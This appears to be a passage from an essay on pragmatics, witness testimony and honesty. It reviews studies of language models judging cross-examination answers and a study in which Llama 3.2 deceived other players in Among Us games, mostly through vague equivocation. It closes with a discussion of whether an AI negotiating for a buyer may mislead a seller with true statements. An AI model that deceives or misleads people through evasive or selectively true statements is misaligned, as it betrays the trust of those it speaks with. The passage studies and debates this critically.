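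Larger models did better at identifying benefits and types of commitment. Step-by-step reasoning did not help in general, and it made the models worse at spotting penalties, lowering their agreement by 0.10 on average. In one example, the prosecutor asked Ofshe how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert, and he mentioned a case in which a court had rejected a line of testimony that depended on his. The annotators' guidelines count this as a damaging admission. The model's reasoning text begins with that label, then notes that the rejection concerned a theory and that Ofshe was limiting the damage. It switches labels several times and ends with "beneficial". Zheng and colleagues think the model confused softening a loss with making a gain, but they do not assume that the text shows how the model reached its answer.

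Some of the models' apparent mistakes are open to dispute. In another example, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she ever falsified an incident report, and she replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once corrected one. GPT-4o labeled this reply harmful to her, partly because jurors may infer that she is hiding something. Zheng and colleagues count it as beneficial because it implies a denial. But GPT-4o's label fits the economists' argument that an innocent witness would have said "no". Which label is right depends on whether the jurors believe the implied denial, which is a question about her credibility and not about what she committed herself to.

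All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. *PragReST* (2026) used the same cross-examinations in an exploratory test of a method for training language models in counterfactual reasoning. The training seemed to make a model better at recognising when an answer hurts the speaker's position, but it did not improve every measure. The older results are therefore a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would judge a witness. They do show that a model can score well at recognising maxims without being able to follow an argument between opponents.

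### Language models as deceivers

Other researchers have put language models in the witness's position of having something to hide. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out the hidden impostors. The impostors win by killing crewmates until the sides are equal in number. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss their suspicions for three rounds and then vote. Meta's Llama 3.2, released in 2024, played every role.

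Milkowski and Weninger used another language model, Gemini, to sort the deceptive remarks into types.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation (vague or noncommittal) | "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." | 91.2% |
| Falsification (stating a falsehood) | "I was in Medbay the whole time", from a player who was elsewhere | 2.2% |
| Concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) | "I finished my tasks quickly", from a player who omits a nearby killing | 0.7% |
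| Unclassifiable | a remark that breaks off | 6.0% |

They suggest that safety training explains the pattern. Developers train models not to state falsehoods, which leaves vagueness as the less risky way to mislead. If they are right, the training works like the perjury statute in Bronston's case. But they did not compare models with and without such training. The language models that played the engineer's game are also evidence against this explanation, since they mostly gave inflated numbers instead of vague ones.

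The figure of 91 per cent is also hard to interpret. The four types include no category for honest remarks, yet the paper applies them to crewmates, who had no killings to hide, as well as to impostors. Some of the "equivocation" may be ordinary vagueness. A separate analysis of the same games found that about 98 per cent of all remarks were suggestions or instructions, such as "Let's all check Electrical next". Gemini agreed with human coders 86 per cent of the time in a check on 50 remarks, so the categories are more doubtful than Gemini's sorting of remarks into them.

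Equivocation was more frequent in games where more players were voted out. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. A simpler explanation is that games with more votes have more meetings, and so more of all kinds of talk. No type of deception reliably predicted who won. Votes against players affected the outcome more than what players said, and impostors won most of the games regardless. The study shows that this model was often vague, but gives little reason to think that being vague helped it win.

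### Which norms should an AI follow against an opponent?

An AI system may also talk to people whose interests conflict with its user's, for example when it bargains on a buyer's behalf. Its developers then have to decide whether to let it mislead them with true statements. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that the answer depends on the role the system speaks in.

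They define an honest act as one that gives the other person good reason to trust you to cooperate in whatever you are doing together. In conversation, they say, this amounts to following Grice's Cooperative Principle, so telling the truth is not enough. In one of their examples, persecutors hunting for Saint Athanasius meet him rowing on a river, fail to recognise him, and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. "Not far away," he says, and rows past. His answer is true but gives less information than the question called for, so by their definition it is dishonest, though the threat to his life may excuse it. They give the same verdict on an exchange about mononucleosis that Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published in 1981, which is almost identical to Janet and Justin's.

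They also add a maxim of *Consideration*. You should not tell people something if you have reason to think that, with your evidence and their stakes, they would not rely on it. A person who has read a favourable weather report may tell a friend to leave the umbrella at home, but should be more careful with someone about to start a climb that rain would make dangerous.

A speaker's role matters because the Cooperative Principle refers to the accepted purpose of the talk. A poker player who bluffs is dishonest if we judge the bluff as an assertion, but not if we judge it as a move in a game that allows bluffing. A lawyer in court may keep quiet about facts that would hurt her client, as long as she does not mislead the court. Someone without that role who withheld the same facts when asked might be dishonest.

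This account needs an accepted purpose, which opponents often lack. If the purpose of Bronston's exchange with the creditor's lawyer was to tell the lawyer everything he needed to know, Bronston was dishonest. But if a witness's role is only to avoid false statements while the examiner probes, Bronston was more like the poker player. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues can say that the rules of the court settle what the witness's role is, but Burger's opinion settled only what counts as perjury. When a speaker's role is unclear, this account leaves it unclear whether the speaker was honest.

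Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think AI systems are in a worse position than witnesses because nobody has settled what role the systems have, which leaves the norms of honesty for them unsettled too. Anthropic describes its model Claude as something like a brilliant friend with a professional's knowledge, while OpenAI describes a tool that can act for its user. Some people also use the same system as a therapist, a doctor and a legal adviser, sometimes in one conversation. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also hold that only something we can sensibly treat as a person can be honest or dishonest. We rely on an alarm clock but can't be betrayed by it, and on their view a system that is purely a tool can likewise be reliable or unreliable, but not honest.

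Suppose an AI system is haggling over a used car for a buyer who would pay up to $10,000, and the seller asks whether $9,000 is the limit. If the system declines to say, it behaves like the lawyer who protects her client. If it truthfully replies that the buyer is seeing another car this afternoon, it behaves like Bronston. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues judge honesty separately for each person who hears a remark, so by their standard this second reply may be honest towards the buyer and dishonest towards the seller. Whether the seller has grounds for complaint depends on whether haggling, like poker, allows this kind of bluff.
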